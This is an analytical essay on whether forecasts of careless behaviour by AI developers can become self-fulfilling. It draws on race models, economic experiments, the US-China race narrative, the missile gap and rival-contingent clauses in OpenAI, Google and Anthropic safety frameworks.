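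*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. If the perceived benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk, both are more likely to accelerate. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, which excludes the possibility that neither does.

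Nobody has measured these payoffs for an actual developer, and they probably differ between decisions. A company may never benefit from skipping a test that mainly protects its own customers, but it may benefit from skipping an expensive test for a global danger, whatever its competitors do. Executives' statements are little help in telling which game a company is in, because a company in a Stag Hunt would sincerely offer to be careful if others were, and one in a Prisoner's Dilemma would gain by making the same offer and breaking it. At most, the arguments support the claim that some safety decisions are plausibly Stag Hunts, where predictions about rivals can affect what a company does.

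### Knowing how strong a rival is

A developer learns from the news how carefully its rivals are likely to behave and how close they are to overtaking it, and these two kinds of information can have very different effects. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level, so safety slows it down. The highest-scoring team wins, and the probability of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level.

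*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the payoffs, which also depend on the enmity e between teams. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − e, so when e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad for a team as disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by Δ in capability. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. The runner-up's expected payoff would then be almost s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win, where e is the level of enmity. It will therefore overtake if s is above Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity doubles that safety level to 0.4 and reduces the risk to 60%.

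Armstrong and colleagues found that danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. Judging from the formula, part of the reason is that a leader who knows its lead is tiny must give up nearly all of its safety to keep it. But this result concerns information about capabilities. Each team in the model works out how careful its rivals will be from how strong they are, so a journalist who correctly predicted the rivals' conduct would tell the teams nothing new. An article reporting that two developers are almost equally capable could increase the danger, even if it predicted no misconduct.

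Secrecy is not necessarily safer. *AI race*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that if this result became widely known, it might encourage a culture of secrecy that prevents rival teams from trusting each other. Askell and colleagues wanted companies to be open about their intentions and actions for the same reason. Such openness is compatible with the result if developers can show how carefully they test a system without showing how capable it is, although test results often reveal both.

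Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources stay fixed and more companies share them, each spends a larger fraction on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster when it does. Up to a critical number of companies, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for them. Above that number, the expected value is negative, but they still race. Dziuda said in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company does this "because other firms are racing". A catastrophe would affect it whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

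Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on danger depends on how many companies there are. With few companies, extra resources can make development safer by paying for more safety work alongside capabilities work. This is one reason the three economists recommend looking at the market's structure as well as how fast it moves.

Their result on commitments bears most directly on predictions of misconduct. If one company can convincingly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. This works only if competitors believe the commitment, so a published prediction that the company will break its word could prevent the benefit even if the company would otherwise have kept it. But a company that wanted to be believed might respond with stronger evidence, such as by letting outsiders inspect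 its work.

### A race in the laboratory

These models assume that companies calculate their best response to each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave when they play such a game for money. The experiment builds on the race model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where careless players avoid the cost of being careful and advance faster, but risk a personal disaster.

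The researchers recruited 471 people online through Prolific. Of these, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company in a race for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Choosing Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved them 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

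Choosing Unsafe also earned more in each round. If both players chose Safe, they received 1 unit of experimental money each, and if both chose Unsafe, they received 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player received 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. These sums were small compared with the prize of 100 units, worth £2, which went to whoever was ahead at the end or was shared if players tied.

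A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback at the end of the race and lose everything earned in it. The probability of a setback was the proportion of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting any data, and both failed. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected players' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it didn't. They added the 10% group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model had predicted. Players in that group chose Unsafe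 64% of the time, and the difference from each of the other groups was barely statistically significant.

The results about rivals came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their planned predictions had failed. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had done so in the previous round. The coefficient was 0.61 or 0.64, depending on whether the analysis accounted for the player's own first move. Either value would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65% for a player who had just played Safe.

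The size of this effect is uncertain. In the model that the researchers registered in advance to study risk preferences, the same coefficient was only 0.28, which would raise a 50% chance to about 57%, and it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). The registered model accounts for each pair's general tendency to play Unsafe, which may explain some of the difference. Fernández Domingos and Han also cautioned that their estimates are associations, because each move depends on everything both players have done so far.

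The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players were more likely to switch to Unsafe the further behind they were. This relationship was barely significant when the analysis included the player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

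To interpret the results, the researchers simulated a population whose members tended to copy whichever of four strategies earned most. The strategies were to always play Safe, to always play Unsafe, or to start with one of the two and then copy the opponent's last move. When success strongly affected which strategies spread, always playing Unsafe dominated at a maximum risk of 10%, starting with Unsafe and then copying dominated at 60%, and starting with Safe and then copying dominated at 90%. But the simulation matched the actual players best when success had little effect on which strategies spread and random variation was high, so it explains their behavior only loosely.

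The players were responding to what their opponents had actually done, and nobody showed them a forecast. An Unsafe move also carried the opponent half a step further than a Safe one would have, which a forecast can't do. The experiment therefore supports the claim that carelessness can spread from one competitor to another, but not yet the claim that predictions of carelessness can start it. A survey did ask players whether they had expected their competitor to choose Safe or Unsafe more often, but they answered it after the race, when they already knew what their competitor had chosen.

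The first round is closer to what a company faces when it reads a forecast, because players chose before seeing how their opponents behaved. Players who chose Unsafe first were somewhat more likely to choose it later, even after adjustment for what their opponents did. If a forecast changed a player's first choice, it might therefore affect later ones too. Having some players read a forecast before the game could test this.

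The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a real developer's carelessness may harm its rivals and the public. Unlike the players, real developers have regulators, reputations to protect, and staff who object. Fernández Domingos and Han listed most of these differences.

### Changing what people expect

Economists have studied expectations more directly with the public-goods game. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001), four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Each token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it, or 0.4 to each of the four players if it goes into the project. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

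The three economists asked 44 students to fill in a table showing how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, and their answers affected how much real money they earned. About half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Just under a third gave nothing, however much the others gave. Repeated two-player games show a similar pattern. Fernández Domingos and Han note that strategies resembling tit for tat, in which a player copies the opponent's last move, are the most common in experiments with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

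This complicates the conclusion that predictions can't matter in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The public-goods game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when measured in money, yet half of the players would have contributed more or less depending on what they expected others to contribute. They evidently cared about something besides money, such as fairness or not being taken advantage of, so for them the game was closer to a Stag Hunt. A company's directors and engineers may feel the same way about safety, and be willing to accept a commercial loss only if other companies do too.

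Fischbacher and Gächter later followed 140 players through ten rounds in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments* (2010). In each round, they asked the players what they expected the others to give. Contributions fell over time. Most conditional cooperators gave a little less than they expected from others, saw that others had done the same, and lowered both their expectations and their contributions in the next round. If AI developers behaved this way, safety spending could fall without any prediction of misconduct, and a pessimistic forecast would only make the decline start from a lower point.

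Changing a game's name can alter players' expectations even when the game itself stays the same. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had Stanford students play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which they called the Wall Street Game for some students and the Community Game for others. The rules and payments were identical. About a third of the players cooperated on the first move in the Wall Street Game, compared with about two thirds in the Community Game. Dormitory advisers had nominated some of the students as especially likely to cooperate or to defect, but these nominations barely predicted how they played. A second study, with Israeli air force trainees and their instructors, gave similar results.

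The name might have changed what players wanted or what they expected of each other, and only the second would resemble the effect of a forecast. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) tested these explanations in *Social framing effects: Preferences or beliefs?*. They reproduced the basic result in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma called either the Community Game or the Stock Market Game. The difference between the names disappeared when only one player had a choice to make, and when one player moved after the other. If the word "community" had made people want to cooperate, it should have worked in those versions too. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2013) tried social labels in a game where one player divides money and the other has no say, and found no effect on how much people gave. Both results suggest that the names worked mainly by changing beliefs about what the other player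 would do.

These experiments are the best evidence that a few words, seen by both sides, can change how competitors treat each other just by changing what they expect of each other. Calling AI development a race may have a similar effect. But the players were strangers who had no other information about each other, and they played for small sums. Leading developers hire each other's staff, study each other's releases and have years of past conduct to judge by, so a forecast is a much smaller part of the evidence they have. It is more likely to change their expectations of a new or secretive rival than of one they know well.

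## The story of an AI race

American developers know each other well, but they and the American officials who write the rules know much less about what China's government intends. A claim about China can therefore change their expectations more. The best-known example of an allegedly self-fulfilling claim about AI is the race narrative, the claim that companies or countries are competing for advanced AI and that the fastest will win. Critics think that Americans who repeat this claim are helping to start the race.

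A developer can hurry without breaking any commitment, so the race narrative is not itself a prediction of misconduct. But a developer that believes the narrative will expect its rivals to put speed before care, which lowers its trust in them. It will also expect to lose a great deal by coming second, which raises the level of trust it needs before acting safely is worthwhile.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of a race narrative from those of an actual race. The narrative can do harm without a race, for example if a legislator drops a safety bill for fear of a foreign project that doesn't exist. Two companies can also do harm by rushing because each sees the other hiring, even if nobody calls it a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned of corner-cutting on safety and a greater risk of conflict. They also thought the talk of a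 race partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals for leadership in AI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, later took a harder line in an essay called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He fears that spreading the story could make it true. But he accepts that AI might eventually let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*).

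*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, raises the same worry. It warns that the accuracy of the arms-race framing matters less than its power to bring about such a race. Verity Harding, who led the project, thinks countries will inevitably compete over AI, but that calling this an arms race encourages nationalism and leaves fewer opportunities to collaborate.

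### From a claim about China to American policy

If the narrative is creating a race, it must do so through a chain of causes. Somebody claims that China is racing, companies use the claim in lobbying, governments adopt policies because of it, and China responds by racing. Each of these events is fairly easy to document, but it is much harder to show that one caused the next.

The claim goes back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The most detailed account of what followed is Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors. It recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was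 a sales pitch. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a US government advisory body chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

There is little public evidence that China's government is racing to AGI. China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy, according to Transformer. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways of developing general AI. The government has also made no concerted attempt to centralise computing power, which a state programme would need.

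But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank that favours strict export controls, pointed out that Chinese executives describe the shortage of advanced chips as the main limit on their ambitions. China may therefore look uninterested in a race that it would join if it had the chips. It could also be keeping a programme secret. The record shows that China wants to lead in AI, but the American claim that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI remains unproven.

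Companies have used the claim in lobbying. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Opponents used money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to set up a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the Trump administration's AI policy, and cited it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

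It is less clear whether this lobbying worked. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but the main reason he gave was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. He also faced strong opposition from companies and investors who disliked the bill for reasons unrelated to China. The race argument plausibly helped defeat the bill, but the website shows only that the bill's opponents thought the argument would help.

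Policymakers openly used the race narrative to justify their AI policies. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", began with the words "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance". The plan sought to remove regulatory barriers and discourage states from passing their own AI rules. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collected similar arguments from both parties. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not burden developers with European-style regulation. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that a country that fell behind on AI would fall behind everywhere.

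*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) blames the arms-race framing for the sacrifice of domestic regulation. But it also reports that many Democrats want to beat China and still think well-designed rules would help innovation, so people can believe in the race without supporting deregulation.

The story of an AI race also doesn't settle what to do about chips. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, partly from fear that China would reach AGI first. The Trump administration also wanted to win, but some of its officials dismissed the idea that AGI was close. David Sacks, then its AI adviser, defined winning as getting the world to use American technology. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If the same story can justify both restricting chips and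 selling them, officials may use it more to defend their policies than to choose them. The story plausibly made deregulation easier to defend, but President Trump had other reasons to want it, and he revoked Biden's order on AI safety on his first day in office.

This account also depends heavily on a few people who share a view. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, and Rendall et al. and Amadori et al. both cite him, so the agreement among these sources is not independent confirmation. Transformer disclosed that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's policy.

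### China's reaction

The final link is the most important and has the least evidence. In theory, the race narrative creates what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. One country invests in AI because it fears the other, the other sees the investment as a threat and invests too, and each round of investment seems to confirm the original fear. Arbel and Tokson argue that the race metaphor itself produces this dilemma.

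*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes such a loop and gives examples of China's response. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. Both look like responses to American export controls and may have had nothing to do with American speeches. The fund was also the third of its kind in a decade, so China had begun to support its chip industry well before the 2022 controls. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* likewise describes a "snowball effect" between American controls and China's response. There is good evidence that China reacts to controls, but the claim that it reacts to talk of a race is mostly an assertion.

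The best direct evidence on the effect of race talk is one anecdote. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting had pointed to the plan's first line and said it made things very hard for people in China advocating safety guardrails. A race narrative could plausibly do harm this way, by weakening the people in the rival country who would otherwise argue for caution. But the anecdote is a second-hand report of one unnamed person's opinion, with no example of a Chinese rule or safety project that failed as a result.

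Other events suggest that the damage was limited. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang announced an international plan for AI governance, calling for global solidarity on AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, saw strong interest in China in cooperating on AI risks. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

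If the critics are right that China's government is still not racing to AGI, then nearly a decade of American claims that it is racing have not yet become self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues say only that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, which is itself a prediction.

American products may have influenced Chinese developers more than American rhetoric did. OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024. OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson use this example to argue that a leader who speeds up often causes its rivals to speed up too, which would be true even if nobody had ever described AI development as a race.

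### The missile gap

The Cold War is a case where historians can check what weapons each side really had. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American politicians began to warn of a "missile gap", and American intelligence estimated that the Soviets might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting about how many missiles his factories made. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

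The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union also expanded its forces, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Anyone who had warned of a gap in 1958 could then have claimed to be right, as could the people who spread the rumour about Merton's bank.

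Kennedy's government kept adding missiles after it knew that there was no gap, so the mistaken belief was not the only cause. Pressure from the air force and Congress probably mattered too. Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to build missiles, especially after they had to withdraw their weapons from Cuba in 1962. In the Cambridge collection, Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, similarly argues that domestic pressures can lock states into competition over AI as much as real geopolitical need can.

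A mistaken belief about China's AI could last longer than the belief in a missile gap did. Analysts can count missile launchers in satellite images, but as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is much harder to count, and experts' assessments of what a system can do are often wrong. The Soviet case also shows that correcting a belief doesn't necessarily stop the build-up it helped to start.

### Accepting more risk

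A race narrative can also change how much danger people are willing to accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes this argument about military uses of AI. It defines a risk threshold as the level above which somebody must reduce the risk. During the Cold War, Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that nuclear power should never expose people to a yearly risk of death above about 100 in a million. He thought engineers in a democracy should measure risks, while elected representatives and regulators should decide which to accept.

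Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argue that AI developers now make both judgements themselves. They say developers use a supposed arms race with China to justify systems that would fail the standards for other critical technology. Developers then hide the lower standards, they argue, by giving terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" weaker meanings than engineers do. The United States set its nuclear standards during a real arms race, so competition with a rival doesn't by itself require lower ones.

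They also think this policy could bring about the outcome it is supposed to prevent. If the United States rushes unreliable AI into its armed forces to stay ahead of China, adversaries can exploit its faults, and the country may end up weaker.

Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, came close to stating the logic that Arbel and Tokson criticise. They report that he ordered the armed forces to adopt more AI and to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Even Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who once took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war, warned with the researcher Dan Hendrycks that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

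Khlaaf and Myers West don't measure any risk threshold before and after a race claim, and they acknowledge that governments have yet to agree on one for AI. They show that people use the race to argue for accepting more risk. It is plausible, but not shown, that this argument has changed what developers do. If it has, some of the change would not count as misconduct. A company that sincerely comes to believe that losing to China is worse than a 10% chance of catastrophe can be very reckless while taking all the care it thinks is warranted.

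### Two essays that may have influenced the industry

People in AI circles sometimes claim that a single essay, *Situational Awareness*, changed the course of AI development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in June 2024. He argued that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and that the United States should spend around a trillion dollars on computing and power to beat China. At the White House in January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a private project to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure. One online commenter argued that the essay probably helped to cause Stargate, because without it Republicans would have been less likely to take AI seriously enough to host the launch.

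The order of events fits this claim, and so does the language used to justify Stargate. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a project that its backers defend by citing the need to stay competitive in the AI race. But the commenter offered no evidence that anyone who planned or approved Stargate had acted because of the essay. Altman had been asking for government money since 2017, if the New Yorker's report is right, and by August 2024 he had called in the Washington Post for enormous investment in infrastructure. Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's AI advisers, later called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", which is hard to reconcile with the view that the essay had won over the White House. The essay did help Aschenbrenner raise money. He soon started an investment fund named after it, which now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mostly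 in energy, chips and data centres.

There is even less evidence about *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay Scott Alexander published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2014. The essay uses the ancient god Moloch as a symbol for competition that drives everyone to sacrifice what they value, even though all of them would be better off if they stopped. An AI researcher suggested on social media that Alexander might be said to have summoned Moloch himself, because his writing had influenced several leading AI companies. The researcher's only evidence was another post, whose writer said they thought about the essay more often than any other blog post. A founder could just as easily have read the essay as a reason to avoid a race, and nobody has shown that it changed any company's decisions.

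### Whether they would race anyway

Many people think the competition was not created by talk of a race. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States and China are investing so heavily because AI could greatly increase a state's power. If so, the two countries would compete even if nobody used the word "race", and the narrative mainly describes that competition. Graylin takes a middle view in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, arguing that the competition is real but may have no finish line that gives the winner a permanent advantage.

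Critics of the narrative mostly agree that the two countries are competing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that rivalry between them was inevitable for now. Critics dispute whether China's government is racing to AGI in particular, and whether the first country to get there will win everything. If both claims are false, repeating them could make the existing rivalry more dangerous. That added danger would be the reflexive effect, and it is much harder to measure than the rivalry itself.

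Some supporters of racing also think it could make AI safer. Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to do safety work at the most dangerous moment. If he is right, warning Americans about China could reduce the risk. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the government cares about safety, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. The argument also depends on a large lead, which another laboratory's rapid progress can eliminate.

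Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the race to AGI is really between American companies, which use China as a justification. These companies would still compete for customers, investors and researchers if nobody mentioned China. The story of a race with China may have more effect on whether governments restrain them than on whether they compete. Arbel and Tokson suggest that the story puts real pressure on developers or gives them a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. If it is only an alibi, believing the story didn't cause the neglect, although the excuse may still have helped developers avoid punishment.

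Grace explains how developers could be racing without a good selfish reason by comparing them to chess champions who play fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The champions really are playing chess, but it won't win them anything. A developer can make the same mistake by rushing to build an AI system that it may be unable to control.

She thinks the mistake is harmful because people use the supposed incentive to justify moving fast, even when it does great harm to everyone else. They also use it to justify giving up on persuading rivals to slow down, on the assumption that anyone with so much to gain from winning would refuse. A company that believes its rivals will never slow down has no reason to ask them to, so the prediction can come true even if they would have agreed.

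## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

AI developers' safety frameworks are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Some of these frameworks allow a developer to relax its safeguards, or excuse it from adding new ones, if its rivals are careless. A newspaper's forecast that a rival will release a dangerous model might be enough to meet this condition if the developer only has to expect the release, but it has no direct effect if the rival must already have released the model.

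### What each clause requires

OpenAI promised in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) not to release a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement until it had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. However, OpenAI may lower its requirements in one of these areas if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has developed or released a system with such capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this exception the day after OpenAI published it.

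The requirement to stay ahead of the rival limits how far standards can fall. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival's rate 3. OpenAI could lower its own to just above 3. If the rival had the same clause, it couldn't then cite OpenAI's conduct to go lower, because its safeguards would already be weaker. So two such companies can't keep lowering their standards in response to each other. But if a third developer had almost no safeguards, both could lower theirs nearly that far.

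Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) was published in April. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well they are safeguarded. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also accept security that only matches what others apply to similar models. These conditions again concern models that already exist, but the passage does not include OpenAI's promises to announce the change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

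Anthropic's policy has moved furthest towards relying on expectations. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the change. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being close to causing a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer that passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Judging that a developer is on track requires a forecast, so from 2024 an expectation could be enough for Anthropic to loosen its restrictions.

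Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, starts from weaker safeguards and promises more only if rivals are careful or far behind. The policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own, such as maintaining its existing protections against people who try to use its models to make chemical or biological weapons, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its strongest promises depend on competitors and apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

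| Policy | What must be true of rivals | Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | One has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Observed | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level |
| Google, 2026 | Similar public models have few safeguards | Observed | Release is easier to justify |
| Anthropic, 2024 | One has passed, or will soon pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Expected is enough | Anthropic may lower its safeguards |
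| Anthropic, 2026 | None will soon have a highly capable model | Expected | Anthropic must delay until it has contained the risk or lost its lead |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All that have one, or soon will, have contained the risk | Partly expected | Anthropic must match them, and delay if necessary |
| Anthropic, 2026 | One has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Observed | Anthropic must try to match it, but needn't delay |

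Doubt about rivals has opposite effects under the OpenAI and Anthropic policies. OpenAI must keep its safeguards if it can't confirm what a rival has done. Anthropic must match its competitors only if it has "strong evidence" that all the relevant ones have contained the risk, so if it is uncertain, it doesn't have to. Suppose there are five competitors and Anthropic is 90% confident, independently, that each has contained the risk. The chance that all five have is then only 59%. If a widely believed forecast of misconduct lowered its confidence in each to 80%, that chance would fall to 33%. But even 59% is hardly strong evidence, so the forecast would probably not change what Anthropic had to do. It could matter only if Anthropic had been almost certain about every competitor beforehand.

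Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, keeps the same three promises about competitors. It also says Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations, a point Anthropic added in April, when it described that month's changes as mostly clarifications. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal requirements, likewise lets OpenAI keep revising its Preparedness Framework.

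### How Anthropic's pledge to pause ended

Anthropic was the first developer to publish a safety framework, and Williams and Freund counted eleven companies that followed. Anthropic called its early policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0 dropped that promise and changed security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model into a recommendation for the industry, though it didn't weaken any safeguard already in use.

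Anthropic said none of its models had yet forced the choice. Openly changing a promise before it requires anything differs from breaking it, so the revision doesn't clearly count as developer misconduct. Critics can reply that at a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major American developers promised governments they would maintain their frameworks as well as follow them.

At least one published prediction came before the change. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote in July 2024 that such policies "will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety promises that reduced their returns, so even a company that began with good intentions would have to behave like one that only wanted profit. Anthropic dropped its pledge 19 months later. Gallagher, who wrote for the Midas Project, a group that monitors developers'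 safety policies, quotes the prediction in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He treats it as confirmed and doesn't suggest that it influenced Anthropic. If Hermle and Leicht were right about the investors, the pledge was in danger even without their prediction.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives the most informative account. In 2023 he helped the research organisation METR develop the idea of these policies, and METR was already suggesting that developers include an exception in case others rushed ahead. Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "I do not believe that any frontier AI company will actually unilaterally pause", meaning a significant pause made because of such a policy. He concluded that there was little harm in companies admitting they wouldn't.

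For any company whose policy still promised a pause, this was a prediction of misconduct. It is unusually good evidence that such a prediction can affect a safety commitment, because the person who made it was rewriting one and gave it as a reason. But Karnofsky worked for a developer and didn't need journalists to tell him how developers behave. His example shows that an expectation of misconduct mattered, not that publishing one did. (Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work for safety reasons later in 2026, although a short pause after a particular incident is not what he had ruled out.)

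Once published, his forecast could influence other companies. Williams and Freund feared that competitors would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so the loss of the pledge worried them less than it worried other critics. They eventually viewed the new policy fairly favourably, partly because they thought it better for a company to be honest than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honour. Anthropic also promised regular reports on its models' risks and a public list of safety goals, but both still rely largely on Anthropic assessing itself.

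### Four explanations for one decision

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to TIME by saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In the policy itself, Anthropic argues more fully that if a careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

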